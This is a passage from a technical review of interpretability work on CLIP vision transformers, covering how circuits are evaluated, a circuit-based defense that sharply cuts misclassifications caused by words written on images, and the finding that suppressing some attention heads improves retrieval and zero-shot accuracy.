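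This measure tests whether a circuit is sufficient, but not whether the network needs it. It also uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that predicted "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score on zebras. Painting out the object leaves the background in both images, so connections that carry only background information can be left out of the circuit even if the network uses them. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits for the object, but it limits how much a zebra circuit explains about the original prediction.

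Searches on different samples of images from one class found circuits that shared 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences between circuits as a sign of redundancy in the network. In the banana example, once the search has dropped one of the two heads, it has to keep the other, so the search order can determine which head ends up in the circuit. Random differences between the samples could also account for some of the variation.

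Żukowska and colleagues then used circuits to defend a CLIP ViT-B/32 against 13 written words. For each part of a circuit, they scaled its outputs with and without the text to equal length and averaged the difference between them. This average gave a direction, and they removed the component along it while the network ran. With one large word on the picture, the share of images that the network classified as the written word fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent. Accuracy on these images rose from 34.7 to 50.0 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0 to 55.8. Text along the border was harder to counter, and defending against it lowered accuracy on clean images by about seven points. Removing directions from the same number of connections outside the circuit did not have this effect.

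Intervening in early layers was already enough. This is compatible with Hufe and colleagues' finding that the word reaches the class token late, because Żukowska and colleagues also change what heads and MLPs write into the patch tokens. The patch tokens must process the shapes of the letters before a late head can pass the word to the class token.

### Heads whose removal improves results

The text heads harm predictions only when someone tampers with the image, but Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* that some of CLIP's heads also lower performance on ordinary photographs. They first tested each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a model trained on Chinese captions, separately. The task was to find the right image for a caption, and the score was the average of how often that image appeared in the top 1, 5 and 10 results.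 Suppressing the most harmful head raised this score from 79.9 to 81.1 per cent. Suppressing all the heads that had seemed harmful on their own raised it to 82.5 per cent, and raised the score on separate test images from 81.1 to 82.6 per cent.

The suppression in Lin and colleagues' Attention Ablation Technique is a form of reweighting, but milder than "ablation" suggests. The method multiplies every attention weight on a patch by 0.1, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the class token's original weight on itself was 0.1, the patches' total weight falls from 0.90 to 0.47. If it was only 0.01, their total falls from 0.99 to 0.91, and the head's output changes little. The method also applies the change when patches are updated, so part of its effect may come from altered patch tokens.

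For the full method, Lin and colleagues search for the best group of heads to suppress. They either use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidate groups, or learn a separate suppression factor for each head. Both approaches use about 1,000 image-caption pairs. Effective groups typically contained 30 to 40 per cent of all heads. With ImageNet examples included in the search data, the genetic algorithm raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points in three OpenCLIP models. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for a Chinese-CLIP ViT-H finding captions for images, but that evaluation included the pairs used to choose the heads. On separate test images, the gain was 6.7 points.

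A search that sets hundreds of switches to improve one score is close to training, so a head's membership in the chosen group is weak evidence of what that head does. It also doesn't show that the head's own term counted against the right answer, since the head may instead have done harm by changing what later layers computed. The benefit also depends on the task. In an image search test with ViT-B, the genetic algorithm's selection raised the share of correct first results from 74.8 to 77.4 per cent for natural images, but lowered it from 17.1 to 14.6 per cent for images of code, formulas and written characters. The search had used only photographs, so its score didn't penalise removing heads that matter for other kinds of image.
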